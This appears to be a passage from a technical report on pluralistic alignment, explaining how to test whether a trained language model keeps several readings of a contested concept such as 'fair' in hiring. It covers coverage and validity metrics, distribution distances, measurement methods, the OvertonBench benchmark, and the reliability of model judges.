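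Whether the model should list the readings or ask depends on how many there are. At these rates, listing five readings takes 40 seconds, longer than asking a question. The dataset of He, Popa and Danilevsky follows a similar rule. With two or three options, the model lists each with a short answer. With roughly four to eight, it names the options and asks the user to choose, and with more, it asks an open question. Some AmbigQA questions have as many as 41 interpretations, more than a user would want to read. "Fair" in the hiring example has three readings, so the model would list each with a short answer.

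That pattern also suits an employer who hasn't chosen a reading. The model could give the verdict and the reason under each reading, then ask which of these concerns matters for the decision. Saparina and Lapata similarly suggest offering interpretations as choices while letting users write their own, which helps when the model's list is incomplete.

The table counts only the user's time, but a bad hiring rule does much of its harm to applicants. An employer in a hurry may prefer a model that commits to reading A, so a developer who trains only on users' satisfaction would undervalue listing the readings in the cases where other people have the most at stake.

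Sometimes nobody is there to read a list or answer a question, such as when software screens thousands of job applications overnight. The model then has to use one reading, so the employer should choose it beforehand.

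## Testing whether the readings survived training

A developer who has trained a model to keep readings A, B and C still has to test whether it does. A falling training loss doesn't show this, because a model can learn the right proportions over option letters and still answer employers exactly as before. This happened with Jo's small model.

### Setting up the test

The developer should choose the aim and the population before training starts. A model that gives one reading per answer, in proportion to how common each reading is in the population, meets the aim of distributional pluralism but not Overton pluralism. Someone who picks the aim after seeing the results can therefore usually find an aim that the model meets.

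The same test then has to run before and after training, with the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring. Without the first run, nobody can tell whether training removed a missing reading or the model never gave it. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, takes base models' answers from token probabilities but asks instruction-tuned models to state percentages, because that gives each kind of model its best score. This is reasonable for ranking models, but in a before-and-after test the change of method could be mistaken for an effect of training.

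Test questions should cover both concepts from the training data and concepts the developer left out entirely. If the data covered "fair" in hiring, a question about "fair" in school admissions tests whether the model can apply the three readings to a new case. But the model could pass by reciting the same three theories. A question about a new concept, such as "qualified", tests whether it has learned to look for readings. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that success on new questions doesn't show success on new populations, and that benchmarks with different names may draw on the same survey.

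Each question needs several wordings, including some that reveal what the user thinks. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models covered fewer views when given a user's belief. An employer who writes "I think our test is fair, don't you?" may therefore hear less about readings B and C than one who asks neutrally. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, so multiple-choice tests should vary both.

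The test also needs questions that people agree on, such as whether it is fair to reject an applicant for having red hair. A model that offers three readings of "fair" in answer to that question has learned to hedge. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend such questions for tests of steering, because a model that invents differences between groups that give the same answer is amplifying stereotypes.

### Coverage and validity

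For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani compare the set of readings that people support with the set that a response presents:

coverage = supported readings presented ÷ all supported readings

validity = supported readings presented ÷ all readings presented

| Response to the hiring question | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 33% | 100% |
| A, B and one indefensible reading | 67% | 67% |
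| A, B, C and seven indefensible readings | 100% | 30% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% |

Each measure is easy to game on its own. A model can get perfect validity by always giving only reading A, and perfect coverage by listing every reading anyone might suggest. Different wordings of the same reading have to count as one. Otherwise, a response that gives A in three wordings and adds one indefensible reading would have a validity of 75% instead of 50%.

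The validity score falls when the model gives a legitimate reading that is missing from the list, as a precision reward does in training. A person should therefore check the readings marked invalid before the developer trusts the score.

A passing mention also counts as full coverage. In the medical cases of *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, models scored 0.85 for mentioning the relevant values, weighted by physicians' choices, but 0.62 when the score accounted for how much emphasis each value received. An answer that gives three paragraphs to reading A and half a sentence to reading C could show the same gap.

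Coverage can be measured within one response or across many. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, sorted sentences from human book reviews into groups with similar content, then counted how many groups appeared across a model's reviews of the same book. Some models and prompts came close to covering the whole range, though rarer perspectives appeared less often than in human reviews. The researchers treat this coverage as Overton pluralism, but it shows only that the model can produce the views across many reviews, and someone who reads a single review won't see the range.

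### The evidence each aim requires

Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which includes work published up to October 2026, describes what researchers should show for each aim. To claim Overton pluralism, they must show both coverage and validity, measured against views that people hold or consider defensible.

For steerable pluralism, it isn't enough that an instruction changes the answers. They have to move towards the target. If the target is a group's distribution of answers, the improvement is

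distance from the group by default − distance from the group under the instruction

In the earlier invented example, women split 40/45/15, while the model splits 90/8/2 by default. The total variation distance between the two splits is 0.50. If the model is told to answer as a woman would and shifts to 10/80/10, the distance falls to 0.35, an improvement of 0.15. If it instead chooses reading B every time, the distance rises to 0.55. In that case, the instruction changes nearly every answer but moves the model further from the women's split. Testing an instruction to apply a named reading requires different evidence, such as whether the verdict changes when the pass rates do.

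Testing for distributional pluralism means comparing how often the model gives each answer with the measured share of people who give it, checking that the model still gives the rarer answers, and estimating the uncertainty in the human figures. A model whose verdicts match people's may still give different reasons for them.

Of the 70 works in the survey, only 29 both pursued one of these aims and defined it in terms of a real population, country or subgroup. Some did this in more than one way, giving 38 combinations of aim and population: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. Many of the other 41 works study individuals, personas or communities outside the survey's categories, so they aren't necessarily weak. The survey didn't use independent coders to check how it classified the works, and its counts describe only the papers it found.

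### Two errors that a good average can hide

Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people answer 70/20/10 and a model predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.10, although the model gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten chose. A second model, added here for comparison, has the same distance but keeps all three answers.

| Model's answers (A / B / C) | Total variation from 70/20/10 | KL, population to model |
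|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.10 | infinite |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The simplest safeguard is to report each reading's share before and after training alongside the overall distance.

The other error, described earlier, occurs when a model swaps the answers of two equally large groups. The table compares this model with one that ignores the groups.

| | People choosing A | Model with groups reversed | Model that ignores groups |
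|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Distance from everyone | | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from each group | | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both models match the total exactly. The steering formula gives an improvement of −0.3 for telling the first model about the groups, so the model would have represented both groups better if it had ignored that information. Wu and Bodhwani present this reversal as a mathematical possibility and don't report a model that shows it.

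Separate results for each group would reveal the error if the groups were large enough. With 30 respondents, a measured share of 80% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so a small difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

### Three ways to measure a model's answers

Researchers can estimate a model's distribution of answers from the probabilities it gives to option letters, from repeated samples, or from the percentages it states when asked how people would answer. The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the survey answers of groups such as Democrats or women. Its average distance from the real answers was 0.550 by option probabilities and 0.229 by stated percentages. A uniform guess would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4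 was much worse than uniform by the first method and much better by the second.

Option probabilities and repeated samples should agree if the model replies with a single letter and the program samples from its probabilities unchanged. They can differ when the program changes the temperature, when the model writes an explanation before choosing, or when there are too few samples. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) takes five samples at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, a 60/30/10 split between readings A, B and C becomes about 69/26/5, and five samples would miss C 76% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model gives C in less than 2% of answers, a developer needs 149 samples without any C.

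Option probabilities can also make a reading seem to vanish. As *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out, many model providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. An unlikely option may therefore have no reported probability, and it would be a mistake to record that as zero.

Stated percentages measure what the model predicts about people, and the way it generates text doesn't tie this prediction to the answer it would give itself. Meister and colleagues showed this with a biased coin. Even when the prompt stated the chance of heads, the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were far from that chance, while the percentages it stated were much closer. The model also came closer when it wrote out 30 flips in one response, perhaps because it could take its earlier flips into account, which it can't do across separate samples. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference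 Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a flight destination produced only two different places, while a single request for a distribution produced 35.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) also found a gap between the two kinds of measurement, using the World Values Survey. Averaged over three open models, the answer with the highest option probability differed from the one with the highest stated percentage on 37% of questions. The stated percentages came closer to people's answers overall, mainly because they were more spread out. But that spread can make a model look better than it is. Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions for its match with one model's stated percentages, because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly.

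Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions. It kept the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages alone, while the average distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture may help with survey simulation, but it would hide the difference between the two distributions, which a test of training needs to reveal. For example, a model could correctly state 60/30/10 for the three readings but still give every employer reading A. The most relevant evidence is therefore a large sample of full written answers, generated with the settings users will get.

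### OvertonBench

Someone has to decide which views a written answer contains. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked the people who hold those views. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, with 15 on American politics and 45 on everyday values, the latter taken from PRISM. One question is whether effort should count towards a student's grade when the answer is wrong, which is close to a dispute about fairness.

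Each of the 1,208 participants, chosen to resemble the American population, wrote their own view on three questions. For each question, they also rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' responses represented that view, and voted on statements by other participants. A program grouped people who voted alike. A response covers a group's view if the group rates it at least 4 on average, and a model's score is the average share of groups its responses cover.

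Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model that covered exactly one group per question would score 0.17. The score was still only 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. On gun control, which had six groups, seven models covered none and one covered two.

The responses may have included more of the readings than these low scores suggest. A response could describe a group's view accurately and still get a 3 from the group's members because it gave equal space to views they reject. With about 60 participants per question, some groups also contained only one person, whose view counted as much as the majority's. A second version of the score weights groups by size, and only DeepSeek V3 did better on it than a response that covered just the largest group.

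The benchmark measures how well a response covers people's views but not whether those views are valid, so adding an indefensible view doesn't lower the score unless it makes people feel less well represented. It also can't detect much false balance, because the researchers removed political questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later scored three newer models on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the ratings people would give. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19. The original eight models ranged from 0.22 to 0.36 on the same questions.

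### Using a model as the judge

The predicted scores are much less certain than the human ones. Gemini was given each participant's written view and their ratings of other models' responses, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the participant's other ratings, without reading the new response, gave an average error of 0.70.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated results. They got this figure by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time, so each ranking still used human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their published predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini, the automated judge, ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation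 is about 0.68. A developer who used Gemini to compare versions of one model could easily pick the wrong one.

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested recognising views in text, a skill that such a judge needs. They had GPT-4o rewrite 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debate website Kialo, each in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. They then gave twelve models and a human comparison group three tasks.

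| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a paragraph | 36% | 44% |
| Match an argument to the opinion behind it | 85% | 91% |
| Say which side a mixed paragraph mostly supports | 76% | 86% |

The strongest models in the study were from GPT-4o's generation, so current models may do better. People also didn't do better than the models on every measure. Their counts were off by an average of 1.01 opinions, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini. Counting opinions seems to be hard for both people and models when the same opinion is worded in several ways.

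For a judge, the kinds of mistakes matter more than the totals. On the 47 counting questions that every model got wrong, 72% of the answers were too high, often because models mistook a rewording for a new opinion. A judge with this flaw would credit a model with three readings for giving reading A in three ways. In the matching task, models identified the right side of the debate more often than the right opinion. Readings B and C both reject the hiring rule, so a judge that made this error would fail to tell them apart. The paragraphs whose side every model misjudged usually conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other, and answers that cover several readings often do the same.

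Developers therefore need to check the judge against people. Reviewers of PluralEval, Mundada and colleagues' benchmark based on Reddit discussions, asked for evidence that its automatic matching was reliable and that higher scores correspond to what people see as pluralism. The researchers replied that a human check of the matching supported their findings.

A human check can also correct the judge's totals. Suppose people label a sample of responses and find that the judge detects reading C in 90% of the responses that contain it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. The real share of responses containing C is then

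(share reported by the judge − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10)

If the judge detects reading C in 90% of the responses that give it and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others, then reported shares of 42% before training and 14% afterwards correspond to real shares of 40% and 5%. The judge would still report C in 10% of responses from a model that had lost it completely. The labelled sample used to estimate these error rates should include responses from before and after training, because a change in the model's style can change how often the judge is wrong.
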